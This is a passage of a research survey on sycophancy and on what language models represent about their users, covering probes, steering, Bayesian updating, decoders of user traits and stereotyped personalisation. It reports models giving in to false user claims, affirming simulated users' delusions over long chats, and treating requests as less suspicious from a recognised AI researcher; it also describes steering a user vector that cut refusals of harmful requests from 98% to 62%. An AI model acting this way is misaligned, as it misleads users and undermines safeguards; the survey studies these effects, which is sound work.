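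The other measurements have the same limitation. From about layer 23, the model's probabilities with and without the user's opinion diverge sharply, and Wang and colleagues interpret this as a second, deeper stage in which the representation itself changes. But they also calculated these probabilities with the logit lens. In another test, they copied activations from runs without an opinion into runs with one, which cut Llama's agreement with the user by 36%, and the reverse swap raised it to 47%. They made the swap at layer 32, where the model has nearly produced its answer, so it should change what the model says whether or not the model has lost its own belief.

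### Giving in on facts and on opinions

A model can also give in on a question that has no right answer. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared this with giving in on facts, using Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the factual conversations, the user makes a false claim, the assistant corrects it, and the user pushes back. In the opinion conversations, the user states a strong opinion, the assistant stays neutral, and the user pushes back. For each kind, the researchers collected 500 replies where the model gave in and 500 where it didn't, and trained a probe to tell them apart.

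The table shows each probe's AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen reply where the assistant gave in than to one where it didn't. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Trained on → tested on | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Facts → facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Facts → opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions → opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinions → facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

The steering results were consistent with this. In Gemma, the direction for facts and the direction for opinions were nearly parallel (a cosine similarity of 0.84, where 1 means identical), and each worked about as well on the other kind of conversation as on its own. In Llama, the two directions were almost unrelated (−0.11). The direction for opinions could change Llama's rate of giving in on opinions by 59%, but the direction for facts changed it by only 19%.

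When a model gives in on a matter of opinion, it can't be because it lost track of a fact. If Gemma handles opinions and facts in the same way, its agreement on facts may also come from a general tendency to go along with the user, which would favour the second possibility. Llama's agreement on facts could involve something more specific to truth.

But this inference is weak because Baez and colleagues took the activations at the end of the finished reply. By then the model has already written that the user is right, and the probe may be detecting little more than those words. The researchers balanced the replies for length and topic but say that subtle differences probably remain. The practical result is firmer. Steering Llama with two separate directions reduced its rate of giving in on opinions to 7%, compared with 14% for a single combined direction, with a similar loss of usable replies.

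### Is the user just another source?

Models need to be able to revise their answers when a prompt contains new information, such as a search result. Itai Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, propose that a model agrees with a mistaken user because it treats the user's claim as information of this kind and gives it too much weight.

Researchers tested two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) on hard multiple-choice questions that each model answered correctly on its own. They then added a sentence supporting a plausible wrong answer and attributed it to different sources. The models followed a friend of the user least often, the user somewhat more, and a professor, a textbook or a lookup tool far more. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better track record. When a user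 and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, a model that changed its answer usually sided with the source.

This may not contradict the earlier finding that expertise doesn't matter, because that test used small models and relied on users' own claims of expertise. Shapira and colleagues also ran two of those small models. A reliable source moved Llama-3.1-8B only slightly further than the user did, but moved Qwen2.5-7B about one and a half times as far. So Qwen's answers, at least, can depend on who is speaking. They may just not be affected by what users say about their own expertise, which is defensible.

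The same study tested for politeness by varying who would see the answer. The prompt said either that the user would see it and could respond, or that only an independent grader would ever see it. The user's false belief shifted the answers by about the same amount in both conditions. The models had understood who would see the answer, because they took this into account in a side task that awarded points only if the user received the reply.

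This is the best behavioural evidence against the idea that models withhold the right answer to please the listener. It is incomplete, though, because training that rewards agreement could produce a habit of agreeing whoever is listening. The prompts in both conditions also specified that only factual correctness counted, which may have weakened any tendency to please.

Models that resisted the user's suggestions also tended to resist suggestions from other sources. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time, while Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. Half of these suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong, so Opus's low rates partly reflect a failure to accept corrections. A benchmark that measured only deference to users would rank Opus well ahead of Sonnet.

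Shapira and colleagues then looked for the weights responsible in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Write ℓ for the model's loss on a reply, which is higher the less likely the reply is. Setting a weight *w* to zero changes the loss by approximately

−*w* × ∂ℓ/∂*w*

They averaged this over 512 replies in which the model had given in to a user and excluded the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions. Of the billions of weights, they then set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining ones to zero. Llama then gave in 37.5% of the time, down from 57.4%, and Qwen 29.4%, down from 51.3%. Removing random weights of similar size had almost no effect. Most scores on general tests stayed close to the originals.

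None of the 512 replies involved an outside source, yet the models also became worse at learning from one. The table shows how far a claim moved the log odds towards the answer it supported:

| Claim | Llama, before → after | Qwen, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| The user asserts a wrong answer | 5.59 → 3.63 | 16.37 → 9.42 |
| A reliable source asserts the right answer | 6.14 → 2.86 | 24.86 → 18.72 |

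In Llama, the side effect was larger than the intended one. If the model were agreeing only out of politeness while keeping its own belief, it should have been possible to remove the agreement without making the model worse at taking corrections. A search using only replies to reliable sources found about a third of the same 1,000 weights, while repeating the original search with fresh examples found 70% to 85% of them. The two behaviours therefore depend on some of the same weights, but not all.

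One result in the study's appendix does not fit this account well. Some of the test prompts expressed a wish, such as "I'd be pleased if you said B", and gave no evidence. Before any weights were removed, these prompts moved Llama off its correct answer as often as a stated belief did (57.7% of the time) and moved Qwen more often (73.6%). A model that treated users' claims as evidence would ignore a wish. These two small models may instead choose whichever answer the prompt favours, whether or not it gives evidence. Removing the weights also reduced the effect of the wishes.

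The account also applies only to factual claims. The edited models still gave about as much undeserved praise and validation as before, which is consistent with the finding that Llama represents factual and opinion sycophancy separately.

### How far should an opinion move the answer?

If a user's opinion is evidence, some shift towards it is correct. Bayes' rule gives the right amount. Suppose an assistant is 80% sure that a little-known library waits 30 seconds before giving up on a request, and thinks there is a 20% chance that it waits 60. The user says 60. Users like this one are right about such details 70% of the time (all these figures are invented, and 30 and 60 are the only possibilities). The user would say "60" in 70% of cases where it is true and in 30% of cases where it is false, so the probability of 60 becomes

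(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.14 / 0.38 ≈ 37%

The assistant should become less sure of its answer but still say 30, perhaps suggesting that the user check the documentation. If it keeps the probability that the user is right at 20%, it has ignored what the user said. Raising that probability to 70% would go too far, because the assistant would be adopting the user's reliability as its own confidence and discarding what it already knew. A probability of 70% would be justified only if the user were right about 90% of the time.

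How the assistant should respond to the same user depends on how likely it thought the user's answer was beforehand. If it had first given 60 seconds a 40% probability, the user's claim should raise that to 61%, and the assistant should change its answer. If it sees only a one in a thousand chance that Python lists are linked lists, the user's claim raises that to about one in 430, and the assistant should correct the user. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a change of mind was justified, because a sensible update sometimes leads to a wrong answer.

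Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, built a measurement on this idea for questions where the truth is uncertain: how a negotiation will end, whether an action is moral, and whether people in a given country would accept it. By a model's "belief" they mean only the probability it states when asked. They asked for its probability of an outcome *X*, and for how likely some piece of evidence *E* would be with and without *X*. From these they calculated what the model ought to say once it has seen the evidence:

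P\*(*X* | *E*) = P(*E* | *X*) P(*X*) / [P(*E* | *X*) P(*X*) + P(*E* | not *X*) (1 − P(*X*))]

The model then gave its actual estimate in three versions of the prompt. The first contained only the evidence, the second added that a named stranger believes *X*, and the third replaced the stranger with "I". The change in the estimate from the first version to the second measures how much weight the model gives anyone's opinion. The change from the second to the third measures the extra weight it gives the user's opinion, which is the part that Atwell and colleagues count as sycophancy.

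That extra weight varied by model. It averaged 1.16 in log odds in Llama 3.2 1B, enough to move an estimate of 60% to about 83%. In Claude Haiku 4.5 it was 0.07, which would move 60% to less than 62%. GPT-4o-mini shifted by 0.40 in total, but 0.32 of that was its response to any opinion, so a test without the stranger would have made it look five times as sycophantic.

Giving extra weight to the user's view is sometimes rational. A user usually knows more about their own negotiation than a stranger called Emma does, but is less likely to know more than she does about customs in another country.

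Atwell and colleagues also measured whether the user's opinion moved the model closer to its own P\* or further away. When a model had already moved too far on the evidence, the opinion mostly made its error worse. When it had moved too little, the opinion usually reduced the error, which they call being right for the wrong reason. The two effects can nearly cancel. GPT-4o-mini's overall error barely changed, even though the user's opinion had a clear effect in each group.

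But P\* accounts only for the evidence *E*, not for the user's opinion. It therefore gives that opinion no weight, although the approach starts from the premise that it deserves some. In the example above, the correct move from 20% to 37% would count as an error. The comparison with a stranger is therefore the more useful half of *BASIL*. A full Bayesian standard would also need the model's estimate of how reliable the user is.

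They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on its own most consistent estimates. The extra weight it gave the user fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but its response to strangers rose from about zero to 0.66. The gap narrowed more because the model began responding to strangers than because it became harder to sway.

*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) reports that models tend to keep their answer when they can check the user's claim, and give in more when checking takes a lot of effort and they have no verified answer of their own. Bayes' rule would partly justify this pattern, since an assistant that is unsure should move further toward the user's view. Whether these models move too far depends on how reliable the user is, which the rate of giving in doesn't measure.

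### Drift over many turns

Models' behaviour differs most clearly from the Bayesian standard when users repeat themselves, as they often do. If the user says "60 seconds" again without giving a new reason, the assistant has learned almost nothing. An assistant that wrongly treated each repetition as an independent report would raise its confidence in that answer from 37% to 58% the second time and to 76% the third. It would end up confident in a wrong answer even though each step looked modest.

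Models change their answers even without new information. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers, and explicit false claims from the user changed 15% to 34%. The problem is smaller when the facts are plain. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a test of seven models in which the user kept insisting on something false, such as that a square has five sides. Depending on the model, between 0.08% and 12.3% of responses affirmed the claim. Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting it, which is hard to describe as either losing a belief or politely hiding one.

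Delusions are a more serious case. *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, November 2026) describes experiments in which simulated users developed delusional ideas over a conversation with Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4-Flash or Qwen. The models affirmed these ideas in conversation, even though they correctly criticised the same claims when shown them on their own.

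Luthra tried to break the pattern by telling the models to be honest, telling them that their replies had made the user more confident, and having them assess their own conduct midway. Each intervention led the models to disagree openly, but once the simulated user resumed the original line of conversation, they were affirming the claims again within a few turns. Neither stating that the user was a senior person nor removing the emotional content had a clear effect.

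Those last two results come from small samples on a single model, and Luthra ran most of the interventions only on Haiku. The model's self-assessments may also be inaccurate. Luthra favors the explanation that the model follows its own earlier replies, so one correction can't outweigh a long record of agreement, but the experiments didn't test this. This would differ from simple deference to the user because the model would be giving too much weight to its own replies.

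Longer conversations don't make every model worse. 404 Media describes a study in which chatbots talked to a partner who showed signs of delusion. The safer models, including the newest GPT model and Claude, grew more cautious as the chats went on. A longer chat contains more signs that something is wrong but also more agreement, and models seem to differ in which they respond to.

A model that can criticise a claim in isolation has the relevant knowledge, but its representation of the claim may still change during a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) tracked the directions in a model's activations that separate factual from non-factual statements. Information that the model represented as factual at the start could later be represented as non-factual, and the reverse. This happened to claims that the conversation was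 about, while general knowledge mostly did not change. A model could therefore come to represent a user's imaginary discovery as real without any change in how it represents facts about Python.

That is the closest match to a change in belief, though the probe may have detected something narrower, such as "true in this conversation". A model needs such a representation to follow a novel or a thought experiment, and it could have one without losing track of the real world.

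Luthra's conversations would be a good way to test both questions. Researchers could rerun them with an open model, replacing its affirming replies with neutral ones and keeping the user's messages unchanged. If the model then stayed critical, its own earlier agreement had caused the drift. A truth probe at every turn would show whether the model's representation of the claim changed before it began to agree, afterwards, or not at all.

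## What does an assistant's internal picture of its user contain?

The user who thinks Python lists are linked lists doesn't mention their age, job or programming experience, but the assistant still has to decide how much knowledge to assume. It might explain what an array is, treating the user as a beginner, or recommend NumPy without explanation, treating them as a working programmer. A user model can therefore contain traits as well as beliefs and intentions. Most research looking for user models in activations has studied traits such as age, gender and education.

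Suppose the user is a retired engineer of 60. Three things can differ:

| | Example | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Who the user is | A retired engineer | Ask the user |
| What the model says about the user | "I can't tell how old you are" | Ask the model |
| What its answers show it assumed | A student ("this often comes up in exams") | Ask it questions whose answers depend on the user's age |

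Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, call an assumption that shows in a model's answers a revealed belief. To measure it, they continue a conversation with questions that a model can answer well only by assuming something about the user. If the user asks where to renew a driver's licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, it has assumed that the user lives in Japan. Another language model judges what each answer assumes, and the researchers combine the judgements by taking an average or a majority vote. For a conversation *x* and follow-up questions *z*₁ to *z*ₖ,

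revealed belief(*x*) = majority of J(M(*x*, *z*₁)), …, J(M(*x*, *z*ₖ))

where M gives the model's answer and J the judge's verdict on it. The user's real traits don't appear in this formula, so a revealed belief can be false.

### A world model or a word model?

Most later work starts from a study by Chen and colleagues (2024). They had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, and trained linear probes to predict each trait from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, gives the probes' accuracy as 94% to 98%, depending on the trait. Chen and colleagues displayed the probes' readings on a dashboard beside the chat, where users could see and change them.

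In a talk about this work, co-author Viegas (2024) asked whether the probes had found "a world model or a word model". When a user writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", the probe classifies them as wealthy. It may have detected the model's representation of the user, or only a word associated with wealth.

Garg tested this by leaving the language model out. He trained a simple classifier on the text of the same conversations, using only counts of words, word pairs and short strings of letters. The table compares its accuracy with that of the published probes and with always naming the most common value:

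| Trait | Most common value | Wording alone | Probe on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 50% | 92% | 94% |
| Education | 33% | 97% | 96% |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 96% | 97% |

The differences between the last two columns are all within the statistical uncertainty. Chen and colleagues also trained separate probes for steering the model, which all scored slightly below the classifier.

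Garg calls the accuracy available from some simple description of the input the floor, and the best accuracy that anyone could get from the full input the ceiling. A probe is informative only in the range between them, the headroom. The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For example, other researchers had trained probes to predict where in the world a named place is. Counting letter strings in the names gives a floor of 0.61, while the probes on Llama-2-70B reached 0.91. With a ceiling of 1, the probes recovered 77% of the headroom (0.30 / 0.39), so those activations contain a good deal of geographic information that the spelling doesn't reveal. For the user's age, the floor is 98%, so even a perfect probe would score only two points higher than a word counter.

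The probe scores therefore neither establish nor refute that Llama-2-Chat has a user model. The role-played users were meant to reveal their traits, so a model with a detailed picture of its user and a classifier that counts words would both do well. Garg concludes that a proper test needs conversations in which the wording doesn't reveal the trait. His classifier also did worse when he trained it on users played by GPT-3.5 and tested it on users played by Llama-2-Chat, falling to 76% for gender, because it had partly learned GPT-3.5's writing style. A probe that stayed accurate across that change would be better evidence of a user model, but the published probes were trained on both sources.

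If nothing in a conversation bears on the user's age, no probe can predict it better than chance. The model may still assume an age, and researchers then have to predict that assumption, which is why it helps to train probes on the model's revealed beliefs.

### A decoder for revealed beliefs

Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce built a dataset called SynthSys for this purpose. It covers 80 attributes, from gender to how often someone exercises. Each example pairs a system prompt that reveals one attribute ("You're conversing with someone who fits in exercise a few times each month") with a user's question to which that attribute is relevant ("How many calories should I be eating per day?"). The researchers kept an example only if the model's answers showed that it assumed the intended value, and did so more than it would without the system prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct,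 they kept about 79,000 of 399,000 candidates.

They then trained a decoder, a copy of the same language model that takes activations as part of its input. The decoder receives the activations from the user's question, but not those from the system prompt, along with a plain-English query, such as what the model believes the user's gender is. It learns to give the answer that matches the revealed belief. The question about calories has the same words however much the user exercises, so the decoder can't succeed by recognising words in it. The model must have carried the information forward to the place where it processes the question. This is better evidence than the probes on role-played users provide, but it shows only that the model retains a trait it has just read, not that it can infer one.

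In the reading test, the decoder had to report attributes it hadn't trained on. The most realistic data came from PRISM, a collection of real conversations whose participants had filled in a survey about themselves. To find the model's revealed belief about a user's gender, Choi and colleagues had it write an imaginary Wikipedia infobox and obituary for the user, and kept the conversations where both implied the same gender. The decoder matched the user's actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the model directly. It matched the revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on users' actual genders did.

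The decoder therefore predicts what the model assumed better than it predicts who the user was, as expected if it reads the model's assumption. But the 73% should be compared with a baseline. If the model had assumed "male" in 70% of these conversations (an invented figure), a decoder that always answered "male" would score 70%. Garg's floor would also be useful, since wording might predict the revealed belief too.

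The revealed belief depended on the question. When Choi and colleagues asked for a story about the user, the character was almost always female, so they dropped that request. They found no suitable requests for the other PRISM attributes, or for the 70B model. This may be a measurement problem, but it may also mean that the model had no belief about the user's gender until a particular kind of text required one.

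Asking a model about its user is a poor substitute for using a decoder, especially with larger models. On PRISM, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct gave the user's actual gender 26% of the time in free text and 6% in multiple choice, while its decoder was correct 47% of the time. Even 47% is poor for a trait with two common values, but the results suggest that direct questions elicit less as models become more capable. Small models can have a different problem. According to the forum post *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, Llama-3.2-3B encodes the user's age in its activations but is poor at stating or acting on it.

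The control test checks whether the decoder has found something the model uses. Choi and colleagues adjusted the activations in 20 small steps until the decoder reported a different value, such as Lebanon instead of Switzerland, and then checked whether the model's own answers changed too. They usually did when the decoder read every layer. A decoder that read a single middle layer was about as good at reading the activations, but the model's behaviour changed much less, because the edits had mostly changed the decoder's report rather than what the model uses.

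The researchers also strengthened small groups of neurons that they had separately linked to France (14 neurons), India (26) and South Korea (8). The model became more likely to write the corresponding country in the user's infobox, and the decoder's report changed to match. The decoder had never seen edits like these in training, so this is some of the best evidence that it tracks a representation that affects the model's answers.

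### Tracing the decoder's answer

A decoder's answer comes without reasons. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, also from Transluce, made the answer easier to check by forcing the information through a short list of concepts. An encoder scores each token's activations *a* against 32,768 learned concepts, keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero:

*a′* = W₂ · Top16(W₁*a* + *b*)

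W₁, W₂ and *b* are numbers learned in training. The decoder receives only *a′*. Because the encoder doesn't receive the question, it has to produce concepts that are useful for many questions.

The researchers first trained both parts to predict how passages of web text continue, then trained the decoder on SynthSys with gender and age left out. After 36 million tokens of web text, and despite the bottleneck, the decoder was about as accurate on these two traits as one that read all the activations. The bottleneck also lets a person look up which concepts an answer was based on.

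For a user described as a woman in the system prompt, the active concepts included one for words about gender identity. For a user with "male-pattern genetic predispositions", they included concepts labelled as the names Jeff and Luis. Another language model wrote these labels after seeing text that activated each concept, so a concept labelled "Jeff" may stand for something closer to "a man". An auditor can tell from the label that something to do with men was active, but not what the model assumed about this user.

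### Belief Self-Distillation

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, use real conversations and let the model supply its own labels. They compress what it says about a user into a short list of numbers that can be read, edited and put back. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model reads a conversation and answers multiple-choice questions about the user, such as whether their income is low, middle or high. Averaging over different wordings and orders of the options gives a probability for each value. Call these probabilities *b*.
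2. A matrix *A* compresses the activations *h* at the end of the conversation from about 4,000 numbers to a user vector of 128: *v* = *Ah*.
3. A second copy of the model gets the question without the conversation. Another matrix, *B*, expands the user vector again and adds it to this copy's activations, which become *h*₂ + *Bv*.
4. The second copy answers, giving probabilities *b̂*. Training changes only *A* and *B*, so as to bring *b̂* closer to *b*.

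The training loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, averaged over conversations and traits:

KL(*b* ‖ *b̂*) = Σ *b*ᵢ log(*b*ᵢ / *b̂*ᵢ)

Suppose the model gives low, middle and high income probabilities of 20%, 70% and 10%. A second copy with no information about the user might give each a third, for a loss of about 0.30. The loss reaches zero only when the two copies give the same probabilities. The second copy isn't given the conversation, so anything it gets right about this particular user must have come through *v*.

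The targets are the model's answers to direct questions about the user, not beliefs revealed by its behaviour. Holmov and colleagues chose multiple choice because the model may hedge or refuse when a question is open-ended. But a model that has to pick an income for the user will pick one even if it had assumed nothing. A separate test is needed to show whether the vector also affects the model's ordinary behaviour.

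They trained the method on about 50,000 conversations and jailbreak prompts for each of three models, covering 13 attributes. To change the vector from, say, male to female, they took the difference between the average vectors of the two groups and added it through *B*. In Llama-3.1-8B, this flipped 78% of the model's answers about the trait. The same method applied to the uncompressed activations flipped 21%, and a random vector flipped 13%. The advantage over uncompressed activations was smaller in OLMo-3-7B (23 points) and Qwen3-8B (13 points). Part of this advantage is unsurprising, because they had trained *B* to change the answers to these same questions.

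Steering one trait also flipped 37% of Llama's answers about the other 12. Some of this may be reasonable, since a change in the model's estimate of someone's income should probably change its estimate of their education. However, 37% is nearly three times the rate at which a random vector flipped answers about the target trait. A developer who edits the model's estimate of a user's gender may well change its estimate of their politics too.

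Holmov and colleagues also trained ordinary probes on conversations that open with an explicit cue about the user, as much earlier work had done. The table gives F1 scores for Llama, averaged over the values of each trait:

| Probe trained on | Tested on explicit cues | Tested on real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit cues | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Real conversations, all activations | 0.72 | 0.70 |
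| Real conversations, user vector | 0.70 | 0.67 |

The probes trained on explicit cues were almost perfect on new examples of such cues but much worse on real conversations. In the other two models, their scores fell from 0.98 to about 0.40, as one would expect if they had learned to recognise the cue sentences. Some of the drop may also come from the labels, which changed from the trait in the cue to the trait the model named when asked. The difference came from the training data rather than the compression, since the uncompressed activations did slightly better than the user vector.

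The result is also a reason for caution about SynthSys, because its system prompts often state the trait outright. Holmov and colleagues didn't run the Transluce decoder on their conversations, and the decoder's PRISM scores suggest that it transfers only partly.

### Does the inferred intent change what the model refuses?

One of the 13 attributes is whether the user's intent is benign or adversarial. In Llama, the position of a user vector along the direction for this attribute predicted whether the model would refuse a prompt, with an AUC of 0.94. Holmov and colleagues gave the model harmful requests and moved the vector towards "benign" without changing the text. The model's refusal rate dropped from 98% to 62%. Random vectors and changing the user's gender had much weaker effects.

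They conclude that refusal depends partly on whom the model believes it is talking to. The steering clearly affects refusal, but the direction may not represent the model's view of the user. A harmful request is usually the best evidence of harmful intent, and about half of the training conversations were jailbreak prompts, so a direction that separates adversarial users from benign ones will also separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Steering along it may make the model judge the request safer without changing its view of the user. The directions for hostile, sceptical and error-intolerant users were also nearly the same as the direction for adversarial ones (an average cosine similarity of 0.91), which suggests that the direction represents something broader than intent. Researchers could test this by asking the steered model how dangerous the request would be if a stranger made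 it. If steering changes that answer too, the direction isn't specific to the user.

*User awareness in frontier models*, a study of more capable models by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, avoids this problem by keeping the request the same and changing the user. The researchers gave Claude the names, email addresses and jobs of 280 people through Claude Code, a programming tool that puts the account's email address in the prompt. Claude Sonnet 5 was 7.3 percentage points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious when they seemed to come from Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training, than when they seemed to come from ordinary people. It was also 5 points less confident that it would act as it had said it would in ethical dilemmas. Invented people with the same employers as the well-known AI researchers produced smaller shifts, so recognising the employer can't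 fully explain the results.

These are revealed beliefs in a loose sense, because they show in the model's behaviour and not in what it says. In the main experiments, a judge found that Claude's reasoning explicitly mentioned recognising the user in only 0.84% of trials. For famous AI researchers, the average shift was only one or two points on most measures, and outright refusals didn't change on average. The prompt stated the user's identity, so the study shows that models use what they know about a user, but it doesn't show how much they infer.

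### Reading a user without a list of traits

With the methods described so far, a researcher chooses in advance which traits to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, instead let a model describe whatever it finds. One copy of Claude turns the activations at a token into a short English description, and another tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make this reconstruction more accurate. The descriptions can mention a user's gender or occupation when the context implies it.

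In one case, the descriptions exposed a wrong assumption about the user. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned the idea that the user's first language was Russian, well before the reply began and even before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", Claude still answered in Russian. They eventually found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. Training on such data would teach a model to look for signs of the user's first language.

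This is stronger evidence that the model represents its user than a high probe score is, because the assumption about the user was false, appeared before the behaviour and predicted it. In transcripts where Claude switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, the descriptions mentioned the language of the coming reply far more than any other foreign language. But the activations may have held little more than a plan to reply in Russian, from which the describing model made up claims about the user. The descriptions also contain many false details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust themes that recur over several tokens more than single claims.

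Researchers could test whether a decoder reads the model's picture of the user or only the text by changing whom the revealing words describe, as with the colleague who thinks Python lists are linked lists. A decoder that reads the model's picture of the user should respond differently to "I own a Rolls-Royce" and "my landlord owns a Rolls-Royce", and so should the model's restaurant recommendations. By this standard, the probes on role-played users show only that information can be decoded from the text. The decoder of Choi and colleagues has stronger support, because its reports follow edits that change the model's behaviour, and Belief Self-Distillation shows that something in the activations controls what the model says about its user. Neither has been tested this way, and both have mostly looked at demographic traits, habits and attitudes. These results don't show whether the same tools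 could read a user's belief that Python lists are linked lists, and neither do the probes of story characters' beliefs.

### Stereotypes

A model that infers a user's traits can also act on stereotypes about those traits. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) studied this in five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of conversations on the same topics, one with hints about the user's race, gender or age (a Kwanzaa celebration, a slang phrase, playground games) and one without. Each conversation ended with a request for five films.

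Hints that the user was Black or was a child changed the recommendations in all five models, while hints that the user was white changed them in none. One possible reason is that the models already represent the user as white by default. Holmov and colleagues found that the average user vector in their three models decoded to a European, middle-income, apolitical and benign man. However, only "benign" was decoded with high confidence, and the average partly reflects who was in their data.

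Yan and colleagues then measured how far the hints moved the activations at the end of the request:

signal = ‖*h*(hints) − *h*(no hints)‖ / ‖*h*(request alone)‖

Conversations with a larger signal had larger changes in their recommendations, with correlations of up to 0.87, though the correlations were weak where the recommendations hardly changed. To test for causation, the researchers removed the average direction *u* of this difference while the model was answering, replacing *h* with *h* − (*h·u*)*u* (for *u* of length 1). This often suppressed the stereotyped recommendations. It worked at least as well as telling the model to ignore demographics, which sometimes made the stereotyping worse. In some models, though, removing the effect of one trait disturbed the effects of others.

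The Rolls-Royce question applies here too. A model may recommend films about Black families to someone who mentions Kwanzaa because it has classified that person as Black, or because Kwanzaa and those films appear together in its training text. The user gets the same list either way, so the harm may be the same. But the remedy could differ, since correcting the model's idea of the user's race wouldn't remove an association between topics.

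A model may not have a single representation of a user's race or gender to correct. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares first names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels as demographic cues, and finds that conclusions about bias depend on which cue a researcher uses. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) infer from similar results that a model doesn't directly connect a user's name or past messages with an explicit description of the same user. A company that tests its assistant only with labels such as "the user is a Black woman" could therefore miss how the assistant treats Black women who don't state their race or gender.

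Testing only one group of users can also make a general shift look like adaptation. In *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026), hearing the user's voice instead of reading the same kind of request made speech models' answers more suitable for children, by 61 percentage points on average, but less suitable for adults, by 47 points. The models had shifted towards answers for children regardless of who was speaking.

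### Showing users what the assistant assumed

Users can't object to an assumption they don't know about. Choi and colleagues suggest that personalisation is probably legitimate if a fully informed user would endorse it. By that rule, it is fine to quote prices in the user's currency but not to give sloppier answers to someone who seems unlikely to check them.

A dashboard could help users judge, but it should show the assistant's revealed beliefs, ideally with the sentence in the answer that depends on them. Suppose the assistant takes the retired engineer for a student. A probe trained on users' actual ages might still correctly display "60", and the engineer would conclude that the assistant had understood. A more accurate probe would hide such mistakes more often. The dashboard should also be able to show that the model has made no consistent assumption, as may have been the case for gender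 in PRISM.

The assistant could also state its assumptions, as in the Verbalized Assumptions method, but only a small share of Claude's reasoning mentioned a recognised user, which suggests that an assistant won't always do this unprompted. It also isn't clear how people would react to seeing these inferences over weeks of use. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed users of personalised models over time, but its prompts limited the models to the information provided and ruled out further speculation about the user.

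## How can an assistant represent that its reading of the user may be wrong?

An assistant can consider several possibilities about who the user is and what they intend, give each a probability, and update the probabilities as the conversation goes on. If it simply assumes that the user is a student, it has no alternative to fall back on when the user is in fact a retired engineer. With these probabilities, it can use decision theory to work out when to ask a question and when to let the user overrule it, although the results depend on how accurate the probabilities are.

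### A probability for each intention

Suppose a user pastes in a page of text and writes "make this shorter". They may want the same points in fewer words, or they may want only the main points. Write *θ* for the intention. Bayes' rule gives

P(*θ* | conversation) ∝ P(*θ*) × P(conversation | *θ*)

The assistant multiplies how common each intention is by how likely someone with that intention would be to write what this user wrote. It then scales the results so they add up to 1.

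In this example with invented figures, users are equally likely to want tighter wording or just the main points. Those who want tighter wording write "make this shorter" 35% of the time. Those who want the main points write it 15% of the time, because they more often write "summarise this". When a user writes "make this shorter", the weights are 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175 and 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075, so there is a 70% probability that the user wants tighter wording and a 30% probability that they want the main points.

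These probabilities are separate from the assistant's beliefs about the world. In the Python example, the assistant might be 99.9% sure that lists are arrays but only 90% sure that the user wants speed. If the user mentions that this is homework, the assistant should become less sure that the user wants speed without changing its belief about lists.

A user's false belief can make an instruction misleading. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) describes a customer who asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays immediately from the customer's current account, which triggers overdraft fees.

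Sikes and Sreedharan used formal planning problems and simulated users to test whether models could infer what the user really wanted in such cases. The models were given the true situation, the user's mistaken picture of it, and the plan the user expected. Even so, Qwen3.5-27B, which did best overall, inferred all of the user's unstated goals in only 15% to 56% of problems, depending on problem type.

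A developer also can't rely on asking a language model for the probabilities. According to *BED-LLM* (2025), a model asked directly about someone's preference often gives an answer that conflicts with what the person has already said.

### When is a question worth asking?

Suppose that acting on the right reading of "make this shorter" is worth 1, acting on the wrong one is worth −1, and asking a question costs 0.2 because it takes up the user's time. If the assistant acts on the more likely reading, it can expect

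0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

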